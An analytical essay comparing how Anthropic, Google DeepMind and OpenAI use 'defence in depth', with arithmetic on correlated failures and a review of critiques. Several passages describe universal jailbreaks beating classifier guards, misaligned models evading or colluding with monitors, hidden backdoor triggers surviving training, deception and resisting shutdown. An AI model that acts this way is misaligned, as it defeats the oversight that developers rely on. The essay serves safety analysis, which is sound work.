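# "Defence in depth" in the safety documents of frontier AI labs, and its critics

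## What does "defence in depth" mean, and when do extra layers help?

Defence in depth means relying on several safeguards, so that if one fails, another still prevents the harm. Armies, nuclear engineers and computer security specialists used the phrase before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI models, now use it to describe how they keep those models safe. Some critics doubt that the safeguards are as independent as the phrase suggests.

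Each safeguard in such a set is a layer. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, adding a classifier guard (a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones), and limiting who has access to the model. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast this approach with a "unitary model" of AI safety, in which researchers look for one technique reliable enough to use alone. They think layers are the better approach because catastrophic harms demand an extremely low failure rate and no known technique guarantees one. They add that layers are redundant only if each is meant to be sufficient on its own, so three measures that stop the harm only in combination count as one layer.

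### Where the phrase comes from

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, agency historian Thomas Wellock traces the phrase to the First World War, when the French and German armies began to back up the front line with a deep system of connected trenches and strong points. Engineers at the Manhattan Project's plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense" ran from trained operators and sealed fuel rods to a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the people running it. The exact phrase seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958, also at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

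The classic statement of defence in depth for nuclear plants is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which an advisory group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency. It describes five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails. Conservative design keeps the plant from behaving abnormally, and control systems catch any abnormal behaviour that still occurs. Safety systems handle the accidents that designers planned for. Accident management limits worse accidents, and off-site emergency response protects the public if radioactive material escapes. Prevention comes first because a plant generally becomes less predictable once it leaves normal operation.

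In computer security, the US Joint Staff (2000) promoted the idea in a brochure for people defending military networks. The brochure used the medieval castle, with its successive walls, as the model.

The best-known picture of the idea is the psychologist James Reason's comparison of defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving (Reason, 2000, *Human error*). A hole in one slice normally does no damage. Harm occurs when holes in all the layers briefly line up and let a hazard through. The picture comes from nuclear practice. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub in 1987, Reason added the holes, and Rob Lee later proposed the cheese.

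None of this gave the phrase a fixed meaning. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reviewed some sixty years of mostly NRC documents and found that authors had used the concept in whatever way suited each document. Even the NRC's own definitions differ. Its strategic plan refers to "successive compensatory measures", while its website glossary requires layers to be independent and redundant, which is a much stronger demand. So a company that says it uses defence in depth has told readers little until it explains which layers it has, what they protect against, and why they would not all fail together.

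### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a system has four layers and each misses one harmful attempt in ten. If the layers fail independently, so that the failure of one makes no difference to the odds for the others, the chance that all four fail is the product of their failure rates:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

(This number and the ones below are illustrative. They are not measurements of any real system.)

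Dung and Mai give a more extreme example. If ten independent layers each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion times, far less often than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. But if the ten layers are perfectly correlated, so they always fail together, the chance of total failure is 10%, the same as with one layer.

Real systems presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. A simple way to model the middle is to add a common cause, meaning a single event or condition that defeats every layer at once. Call its probability c. Either the common cause strikes and everything fails, or it doesn't, with probability 1 − c, and the layers have to fail separately. The chance that all fail is then

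c + (1 − c) × (product of the separate failure rates).

With four layers at 10% and c at 2%, this gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 2.01%. That is about 200 times the 0.01% for independent layers.

| Number of layers, each failing 10% of the time | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
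| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.00% |

In the right-hand column, the second layer is still well worth having. Layers after the third add almost nothing, because the total can never fall below c. A single strong layer that fails 1% of the time now works better than ten layers that each fail 10% of the time, provided that 1% includes failures from the common cause.

This changes which layer is worth adding next. Adding a fifth layer that misses only 1% of attempts, but fails from the same common cause as the four above, leaves the overall miss rate at about 2%. Adding a layer that misses half of all attempts, but fails for unrelated reasons, lowers it to about 1%. Dung and Mai draw the same lesson for research priorities: a technique that fails more often can deserve more effort than a reliable one if its failures correlate less with those of other techniques.

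Failures are correlated when the failure of one layer makes the others more likely to fail. A common cause that makes every layer fail together is the extreme case, but weaker correlation can also remove most of the benefit of extra layers. If the first of four layers fails 10% of the time, and each later layer fails half the time once those before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%. If each layer failed 10% of the time independently, the chance would be 0.01%.

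The failure rate of a whole layered system is also hard to measure. A team can estimate a 10% failure rate by testing a layer a few hundred times, but it would need tens of thousands of trials of the whole system to see even a few failures at a rate of 0.01%. In practice, such a low figure tends to come from multiplying the layers' failure rates, and the result is only as accurate as the assumption that the layers fail independently. The IAEA advisory group made a similar point about reactors. With several independent levels, each component needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can check against experience. Each component has to be far more reliable if the levels are fewer or less independent, and the data then become scarce and highly uncertain. The group also listed common-cause effects among those that are hard to quantify with probabilistic methods.

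### Coverage, independence and upkeep

The product rule describes a real system only if three conditions hold. Each layer must be on the path the harm takes (coverage), the layers must not fail for the same reason (independence), and each layer must be in place and working (upkeep). The Joint Staff brochure covers all three. It advises leaving no avenue of approach unprotected, not expecting the same method repeated on successive barriers to stop a variety of attacks, and keeping the measures running around the clock.

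An extra layer reduces the risk of a harm only if it covers that harm. A layer that the harm never meets fails 100% of the time against it, so adding that layer leaves the combined failure rate unchanged. A classifier guard sits between the user and the model, so it can't stop a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and runs them elsewhere without the guard. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) accordingly treat security against theft separately from safeguards on ordinary use. A company with six safeguards may have four on one path to disaster and only one on another, so safeguards need to be counted separately for each path.

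Independence has had the most attention from nuclear engineers. The IAEA group calls it a key element and warns that a fire, flood or earthquake can both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it. Its remedies depend on the type of shared cause. Physical separation keeps one fire from reaching two backup systems. It doesn't help when both systems contain the same design error, so for that the group recommends diversity, meaning equipment that does the same job in a different way. Where independent levels are not feasible, as with the sudden rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, the group relies on choice of materials, inspection and extra safety margins to make the failure itself unlikely. Nearly three decades later, the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) upholds the concept but calls for stronger implementation, including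 through adequate independence.

Common causes can be mundane. *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives a surgical example. Hospitals guard against operating on the wrong side of the body with labelled X-rays, a mark that the surgeon makes on the patient's skin, and a final check in the operating room. In an emergency, the technician rushes the X-ray, the patient is unconscious when the surgeon first sees them, and nobody does the final check properly. The three checks look separate, but they all depend on having enough time. AHRQ cautions that the Swiss cheese picture can mislead here because it suggests that the holes in different slices are unrelated.

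Reason's example of failed upkeep is Chernobyl, where operators violated plant procedures and switched off successive safety systems before the explosion. Someone who believes a system has four independent layers may be tempted to switch one off, because a rise in risk from 0.01% to 0.1% still looks tiny. The IAEA group rejects this reasoning, saying that having several elements of defence does not justify running the plant with one of them missing. Poor upkeep can also mean that the layers are not independent, since Reason traces many lasting holes to decisions by designers and managers that lead to understaffing, time pressure or alarms that nobody trusts, and one such decision can weaken several layers together.

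### Blocking harm and detecting it

Some layers, such as a locked door or a model's refusal, block a harmful act before it succeeds. Others detect the act, sometimes after it has happened, and prevent harm only if somebody responds in time. The US National Security Agency's *Defense in Depth*, an undated guide, recommends both protection and detection at every layer, and pairs detection with the ability to react.

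A monitor's failure rate should include failures of the response it triggers. If a monitor notices 90% of attacks and the response arrives in time for half of those, together they stop 45%. The failure rate to multiply with those of the other layers is therefore 55%, not 10%. Layers that depend on the same response can also fail together. For example, three monitors that alert the same on-call team are all useless when the team is asleep. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* does not count barriers that detect or delay an intruder at a nuclear site as independent, because they all need a response.

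The value of a detecting layer depends on the time between detection and harm. Most reactor accidents develop slowly enough for staff to diagnose the problem and restore what failed. If a monitor flags a conversation an hour after a model has given out dangerous instructions, the developer can't take the instructions back, but can still limit repeated attempts by cutting off the user and fixing the vulnerability. Repeated attempts are a serious problem for any layered defence. An attacker with a 0.01% chance of getting through on each attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in ten thousand independent attempts.

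### What layering costs

The main worry in OscarD's forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (2025) is that an intelligent adversary, unlike a fire or a flood, can probe every layer for a weakness they share and attack there. A sufficiently capable adversary may get past any number of weak layers with little more effort than the first one took, in which case a single very strong layer would have been better. This means that c in the formula is not fixed. Attackers work to raise it, and once they have found a shared weakness, it is close to 100% until somebody fixes the flaw.

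The post also objects that a small team working on many layers may finish none of them well, and that each added layer makes the whole harder to reason about. This is a fair objection when the budget is fixed, but less so when a layer is added to work that is already sound. Nuclear practice tries to keep earlier layers sound as later ones are added, and the IAEA group forbids using accident management as an excuse for design faults at earlier levels.

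With AI, the adversary can be a person or the AI itself, depending on the risk. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, from misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. A layer can protect against one and do nothing about the other. For example, vetting users helps against would-be attackers, but it doesn't stop a model from causing harm while working for an honest customer.

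## What do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mean by it?

Anthropic has used the phrase mainly for safeguards against misuse, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI apply it to misalignment as well. Anthropic also wrote it into a policy that limited what the company could release. Google DeepMind used it in a research paper and OpenAI in a statement of principles, neither of which is binding.

### Anthropic: layers against misuse

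Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. The versions discussed here tied safeguards to capabilities. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the model needed protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These comprised a Deployment Standard, which covered misuse of the released model, and a Security Standard, which covered theft of its weights.

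In October 2024, seven months before it first used these protections, Anthropic published a plan for the deployment side with four layers:

- access controls, which adjust the safeguards to the group of users
- classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time
- slower monitoring classifiers that examine answers in more detail
- detection of jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards) after they happen, with procedures for patching them quickly

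Anthropic called the plan "non-binding". Each layer was meant to catch misuse that had passed the earlier ones, but the first two, access controls and classifiers, don't really work that way. The access controls were for partners, such as safety testers, who needed looser safeguards than the public, and Anthropic would vet them to compensate. So an ordinary user would face the classifiers without any vetting, and a vetted partner might face weaker classifiers. For most users the plan had three layers, two of which acted after misuse had happened.

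Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists "Defense in depth" as one of seven criteria in its Deployment Standard. The criterion requires a series of layers, "each designed to catch misuse attempts that might pass through previous barriers". Its one example is a high overall recall rate, which means that refusal techniques catch a large share of harmful requests, but a single very good technique might achieve that.

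The criterion does not specify a number of layers or a failure rate, or require the layers to fail for different reasons. It is therefore closer to the NRC's loose phrase "successive compensatory measures" than to its demand for independent and redundant layers.

On paper, the criterion had consequences. Anthropic had to write a report arguing that it met all seven criteria, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument succeeded. If it failed, Anthropic committed to restricting deployment and further scaling. It could use interim measures, such as blocking some answers, but if those were inadequate it would withdraw the model. That is a fairly strong commitment for a voluntary policy, but the wording was loose and Anthropic judged its own compliance. Anthropic dropped the criterion when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

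### What Anthropic counted as a layer

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 protections to a released model in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule this out. A table in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) matches safeguards to the seven criteria and lists four measures under defence in depth: real-time classifier guards, offline monitoring, a bug bounty and threat intelligence.

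Of these four, only the classifier guards can block an answer before the user gets it. They are language models that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples of forbidden and permitted conversations. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Offline monitoring is more accurate because it has more time and computing power, but Anthropic acknowledges that this monitoring can't intervene right away. The bug bounty pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. For threat intelligence, Anthropic hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

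The last three measures find holes so that Anthropic can repair them. The same three make up the table's entry for monitoring, which is a separate criterion. Without them, the entry for defence in depth would contain one measure.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a companion document from the same month, describes the defences differently and more accurately. It counts two barriers: the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, and the classifier guards. It lists the bug bounty, threat intelligence, offline monitoring and red-teaming as ways of "learning about the issue" once a jailbreak has got past both barriers.

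Even a count of two barriers may be too high. Anthropic notes that many publicly known universal jailbreaks could get round the refusals of most AI models at the time. In a footnote, it says that a failure of the output classifiers, in which harmful questions get answers, is worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available. If refusal training were a strong second barrier, losing the classifiers for a while would matter much less. The classifiers therefore seem to have provided most of the real-time protection against a determined attacker.

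An earlier version of the classifiers was hard to beat. In a public challenge, 339 people got past it on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four of them did so on all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours. The company cautions that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and might be less robust. These figures measure only how well the system blocks answers, so they don't show how much the other measures add.

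The value of the others depends on how the attacker works. Anthropic expected someone building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that stopped working after a few days would be of limited use. To test rapid repair, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date and trained a classifier on AI-written variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The repair also increased the share of harmless material that the classifier blocked on one set of advanced biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

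Anthropic expected that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. Monitoring and the bug bounty are therefore serious layers of defence against a project that takes months, but they do little against someone who needs only an afternoon of good answers and can wait for a jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is lower against threats that need only a small amount of guidance.

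The criterion does not mention shared failure, but Anthropic's description of its main threat implies it. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that reliably gets past both the model and the classifiers around it, so by definition it is a common cause of failure for the two real-time barriers. The companion report also includes what nuclear engineers would call diversity, which means adding defences of a different type, such as classifiers that read the model's internal activity or simple text-matching filters. The report lists this as a step the company might take if jailbreaks became too easy, not as a requirement.

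This use of the phrase doesn't cover theft or misalignment. The Security Standard, which deals with theft, has four criteria, and defence in depth isn't one of them, even though Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to meet the standard. Once a model can do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, version 2.2 requires a written case that the company has reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels.

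### Google DeepMind: misuse, misalignment and monitoring

Shah and colleagues use the phrase more broadly in the approach paper that Google DeepMind published in April 2025. Against misuse, it means combining safeguards inside the model with safeguards around it. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and, where they can, suppress its dangerous capabilities. They then add monitoring and restrict who has access.

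The case for the outer safeguards is that training may never be enough. Shah and colleagues point out that after a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers, image classifiers are still easy to fool for anyone with full access to them. They think jailbreaks may be similarly hard to prevent.

The paper describes "two lines of defense" against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intended. The second limits the damage if that fails, by treating the model like an untrusted employee, with restricted access, logging and constant monitoring. The paper also uses the phrase "defense in depth", in two slightly different senses. In the extended abstract, it is the reason for having a second line, since training will in practice leave "some holes". In the main text, it describes the second line itself, which combines monitoring with computer security.

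A narrower use concerns the tools for detecting misuse. Shah and colleagues discuss small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, separate language models that score conversations for harm, general-purpose models told to look for misuse, and human reviewers. They recommend combining these because they have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", meaning that what makes one detector fail will not always make another fail. Human reviewers are slow, for example, but they may not be fooled by a jailbreak that works on language models.

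This states the independence condition as the reason layering works, which is more than Anthropic's criterion or OpenAI's principle offers. "Somewhat" is also a fair hedge. But according to the paper, research on combining such techniques has not quantified the benefit, so readers don't learn how far the layers meet the condition.

The same passage also suggests combining detectors to save money. A small model checks every prompt and passes only the uncertain cases to a larger one. Detectors arranged like this form a single layer, because the large model can't catch anything the small one has cleared. If the small model confidently clears 10% of harmful prompts, the pair misses at least 10%, however good the large model is. Shah and colleagues recognise this when they discuss monitoring for misalignment, where they want the cheap first stage to have high recall, even if it raises many false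 alarms. Anthropic's 2024 plan sketched a similar arrangement, in which a cheap model would scan content and trigger a more advanced one if it found anything suspicious.

The paper treats independence most carefully in its discussion of misalignment. Shah and colleagues advise developers to monitor a model with techniques that are, ideally, decorrelated from those used to train it, because monitoring is meant to catch what training missed. If developers train a model until a particular monitor stops flagging it, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways that the monitor can't detect. They also consider the risk that an AI monitor is itself misaligned and deliberately fails to report misbehaviour. One remedy is to use a monitor too weak to collude, and another is to paraphrase the model's outputs to make it harder for the two systems to exchange signals.

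They apply the same caution to people, and say the team that tests the safeguards against misuse should be separate from the team that builds them, "to reduce the risk of shared blind spots". The testers could be other experts inside the company or an outside partner. They should also get advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in more effort. Separate testers are more likely to notice if the layers aren't independent, though using them doesn't make the layers any more independent.

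None of this commits Google DeepMind to anything. Shah and colleagues describe their approach as an exploratory research agenda with many open problems. They leave the practical work of preventing misuse to the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) applies the phrase "defence in depth" to AI agents working inside Google, where system-level security is meant to protect the company even if the agents are imperfectly aligned.

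### OpenAI: one stack for everything

OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* makes defence in depth one of five core principles. The others are learning from experience under uncertainty, safety methods that scale with capability, human control, and community effort. OpenAI summarises the principle as "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy" and says it draws on aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles.

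Four of the stack's seven parts are kinds of training: teaching models safety values, teaching them to handle conflicting instructions, making them reliable under uncertainty, and making them robust to adversarial inputs. The other three are outside the model: monitoring after release, open-source intelligence (gathering information from public sources), and information security. OpenAI wants this one stack to stop both adversarial attacks and failures of alignment.

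According to OpenAI, layering means arranging defences so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". That can be true only if every defence can block every kind of incident, which is the coverage condition from the previous section. The table below checks OpenAI's list against three ways things could go wrong. The entries are judgements based on what each safeguard normally does.

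| Safeguard | Jailbreak through the ordinary interface | Stolen weights, run elsewhere | Misaligned model, honest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training (four kinds) | Yes | Only until the thief trains it away | Yes, except for training against adversarial inputs |
| Monitoring after release | Yes, if the response comes in time | No | Yes, if the response comes in time |
| Open-source intelligence | Indirectly, by finding published jailbreaks | Indirectly, by finding signs of a leak | No |
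| Information security | No | Yes, by preventing the theft | Only if the model tries to reach systems it shouldn't |

No column has a plain "yes" in every row. Information security doesn't stop someone from jailbreaking ChatGPT by typing into it, and can be working perfectly while the model explains how to make a weapon. If the weights are stolen, OpenAI's monitoring no longer applies, and Shah and colleagues note that a little further training easily removes current safeguards. Preventing the theft is therefore close to being the only layer of defence against misuse of stolen weights.

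This greatly changes how often an attack would succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven parts fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. An attack that had to get past all seven would succeed once in ten million attempts. An attack that had to get past three would succeed once in a thousand, and an attack that had to get past one would succeed once in ten.

More charitably, the sentence may express a goal more than a fact about OpenAI's own safeguards, since it describes an approach that OpenAI admires in other industries. The next paragraph more modestly says that each safeguard has its own strengths and gaps, and that stacking them reduces the odds of something slipping through. This weaker claim is reasonable, but it undercuts the stronger one, because an incident can occur in a safeguard's gap without the safeguard breaking down.

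The closest OpenAI comes to discussing shared failure is its remark about different strengths and gaps. The remark implies that the gaps fall in different places, but OpenAI gives no reason to think so and doesn't consider what might defeat several layers together. It says it tests components individually and end-to-end. End-to-end testing is the right kind of check because it can reveal whether attacks that beat one layer also tend to beat the rest, but the statement includes no results.

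The principle is not binding either, and nothing in it would delay a release because a layer was missing. OpenAI presents the statement as a snapshot of its current thinking and says it isn't certain that everything in it is correct. It refers readers to its Preparedness Framework and system cards for the criteria that a model must meet before release.

### The three compared

OpenAI makes the strongest claim for its layers of safeguards but gives the least explanation of why they would fail independently. Google DeepMind's researchers explain this best, but their explanation appears in the least binding of the documents.

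| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | RSP 2.2 and two reports, May 2025 | Approach paper, April 2025 | Statement of principles, 2025 |
| What is layered | Refusal training and classifier guards, plus measures that find holes to repair | Model training, monitoring, access limits and computer security; also detectors within monitoring | Four kinds of training, monitoring, open-source intelligence and information security |
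| Risk | Misuse, especially for weapons of mass destruction | Misuse and misalignment, mostly with separate safeguards | Misuse and misalignment, with one list |
| How binding | Condition for release until February 2026, judged by Anthropic | Research agenda | Guiding principle |
| Shared failure | Absent from the criterion, but implied in the definition of a universal jailbreak | Discussed, with the benefit of combining detectors unquantified | Not discussed |

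## Could one cause defeat all the layers?

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a reply to OpenAI's statement of principles, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) suggests that the model itself could be the common cause that defeats several safeguards. He worries that "in a crisis, all relevant correlations go to 1". The phrase echoes a saying among investors that holdings which normally move independently all fall together in a crash.

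### A very capable model as the common cause

Mowshowitz considers what happens if safety training fails and a very capable model acts against its developer's intent. He counts four layers behind the training: testing, safeguards that act while the model is running, monitoring, and investigation with enforcement. He argues that the skills that get a model past one of these mostly get it past the others, so the developer should think of the four as "maybe one effective 'reroll' at most", meaning one more chance after training has failed.

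If training and the four other layers each fail 10% of the time, independently, all five fail together 0.001% of the time (0.1⁵). With only training and one reroll, both fail 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), which is a thousand times more often.

The slogan is stronger than this conclusion. If the correlations were 1, the four extra layers would add nothing, and the chance of total failure would stay at 10%. For the four together to be worth one reroll, each has to stop the model about 44% of the time when every layer before it has failed (0.56⁴ is about 0.1). So Mowshowitz could be right about the total even if each layer stops the model fairly often when the earlier ones have failed.

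He also thinks safeguards are quite likely to stop working just as their failure becomes more dangerous, because greater capability can cause both. If he's right, a good safety record with weaker models is poor evidence about the models that matter most.

Mowshowitz says layering is almost never a bad idea. He concedes that it can work against misuse and against strange but non-malicious behaviour, where a system can "fail early, then recover later on". A model that misreads an instruction isn't trying to hide the mistake, so a monitor may well catch it. He may be a little too optimistic about misuse, given universal jailbreaks, but a developer can still fix the vulnerability afterwards, which is the kind of recovery he has in mind.

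### What the measurements show

Mowshowitz's argument is about how skills carry over from one task to another, but he offers no measurements. The closest evidence comes from weaker systems.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a seven-layer defence against jailbreaks on a single model. The layers' failures were positively correlated in all fifteen measurable pairs. Most of the correlation disappeared once the experimenters accounted for how hard each attack was to stop.

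Even when layers have no flaw in common, most of the benefit of layering can be lost if some attempts are hard for all of them to stop. Suppose that 90% of attempts are easy to stop and each layer misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer misses 55% of those. Each layer then misses 10% of attempts overall. Four such layers all miss 0.9 × 0.05⁴ + 0.1 × 0.55⁴ of attempts, or about 0.92%, which is some ninety times the 0.01% expected if the layers failed independently. The most useful addition would be a layer that easily stops the hard attempts.

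AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews work by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. Other work in the review found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge is biased towards models that resemble it.

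These results matter to companies that use one AI model to check another, and the trend as models become more capable is the one Mowshowitz fears. But the results mostly concern unintentional mistakes, so they are good evidence that a monitor may share the blind spots of the model it watches, and much weaker evidence about a model that is deliberately trying to evade its monitor. More broadly, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

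### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Mowshowitz's argument is about what happens after training fails. Dung and Mai ask whether the methods for making a model safe in the first place would fail under the same conditions. They posted their study in October 2025, and the proceedings version appeared in July 2026. It judges seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique may well fail:

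- **Safety tax:** the technique costs so much, often in lost performance, that developers won't use it.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.
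- **Checking:** judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model behaves well in situations like those in its training and dangerously in others.

The table gives the ratings from Dung and Mai's own table.

| Technique | How it works | Prone to | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation | |
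| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | The same five, plus collusion | |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which developers hope will outperform its teacher | The same six as AI feedback | |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation | Safety tax |
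| Representation engineering | Researchers find internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, and adjust it | Deception, generalisation | |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results | Safety tax, generalisation | |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals in the world | Safety tax | Capability, collusion |

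The first three techniques are cheap, and developers already use human and AI feedback widely. All three share five of the seven failure modes, and AI feedback has the same failure modes as human feedback, plus collusion. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to a shared training method, in which a model first learns most of its abilities from a large amount of data and developers then adjust its behaviour with feedback. A developer who applied all three techniques would have three layers, but the second and third would cover very few conditions that the first did not.

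There is some experimental support for the idea that one cause could defeat all the layers. Dung and Mai cite Hubinger and colleagues, who planted a hidden trigger that made a model produce undesirable behaviour. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against adversarial inputs could fail to remove it, even when used together. This matters particularly for OpenAI's list, because four of its seven safeguards are kinds of training.

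Debate and representation engineering make a much better pair. If models learn early to deceive, representation engineering may fail, but Dung and Mai expect debate to expose the deception. If AI abilities jump suddenly, the human judge may be unable to follow a debate, but representation engineering should still work. Debate may also fail because of collusion, emergent misalignment or work that is hard to check, and representation engineering should still work in those cases too. According to the table, only dangerous generalisation threatens both. A model might argue honestly in every training debate and show the internal activity that researchers associate with honesty, yet behave differently on a task unlike any it has seen.

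Even this pair may be more closely linked than the table suggests, because the failure modes can be correlated with each other. A model pretending to share its developers' goals has a reason to collude with its opponent in a debate, especially if the opponent is a copy of itself. Deception would then threaten representation engineering directly and debate through collusion. The formal results in favour of debate rest on idealised assumptions, and Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system with debate built into it.

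Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no failure mode, even if both unclear entries in the table turn out badly. But Scientist AI has a high safety tax, and nobody knows whether developers could combine it with today's training methods. Adding representation engineering to human feedback is more practical. According to the table, this reduces the number of conditions that threaten every layer from five to two, deception and dangerous generalisation. Those two, however, are close to the crisis Mowshowitz describes.

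Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. If models began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to another training method, designed to make such resistance less likely. This kind of depth differs from using every method at once, and it helps only if developers notice the problem in time.

### How much weight the study can bear

The entries in the table are Dung and Mai's judgements. They call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and attach no probabilities to it, so the number of shared failure modes doesn't translate directly into a correlation. Suppose a condition arises 10% of the time, and two techniques each fail in half of those cases and never otherwise. Each fails 5% of the time, and if they fail independently once the condition has arisen, both fail 2.5% of the time. That is ten times the 0.25% that full independence would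 give, but adding the second technique still halves the failure rate.

Dung and Mai leave monitoring and safety evaluations out of their study to keep it focused. They say these approaches are promising additions because they differ so much from the ones they rate. But all three companies rely on monitoring. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence on whether several kinds of training amount to several layers, but almost none on whether training and monitoring would fail together. Mowshowitz thinks they would, but so far only his own argument supports this.

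Foom, a science journalism site, reported that the safety techniques companies use do not satisfy defence in depth. That goes further than the study, because Dung and Mai didn't examine any company's full set of safeguards. It is easier to defend Dung's own comment to Foom that there had "not been much systematic thinking" about what a defence-in-depth approach to safety means.

Dung and Mai's table is also inconsistent with their text. They write that systems built by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks the technique as free of both. This inconsistency appears in both the October 2025 preprint and the proceedings version. Their discussion seems to match the text, since it lists only debate and Scientist AI as safe from early deception. They also conclude in the text that capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table marks this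 as unclear.

These slips affect one recommendation. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because they have the fewest failure modes. If the text is right and the table is wrong, iterated amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering, which is far cheaper. The finding about the cheap methods still holds, because the text and the table agree on all three of them.

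### Does the model know what it is up against?

Mowshowitz's argument assumes that a misaligned model can find a way past each safeguard. Defenders of layering reply that the model will have incomplete information about which safeguards are in place, and that it can't safely get more by probing, which risks setting off an alarm. A model that is caught once may lose its access, be retrained or never run again, whereas a human attacker can open a new account.

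The analogy with a crisis in which everything fails together is weaker when harm takes many acts, because a monitor then has many chances to detect one. A monitor that detects only one harmful act in ten would have about a 96% chance of detecting at least one of thirty, if its chances on each were independent. But that figure depends heavily on independence, and whatever hid the first act may well hide the next. Repeated chances also don't help if a single act does irreversible damage.

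A developer also has some control over how much a model knows about its safeguards. The companies describe their safeguards in public, and future models may learn from those documents. Details such as which monitors are running on a given task are easier to keep secret. A developer that relies on secrecy would have to check what its models know, and would be wise to test its safeguards on the assumption that the models know these details.

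Another reply is that some layers weaken the adversary as well as blocking it. Restricting a model's access to computers, memory or other AI systems, when it works, leaves the model fewer ways to attack the other safeguards and so makes them more reliable. This is a good reason to prefer limiting what a model can do over adding another system to judge its behaviour, though such limits also make the model less useful.

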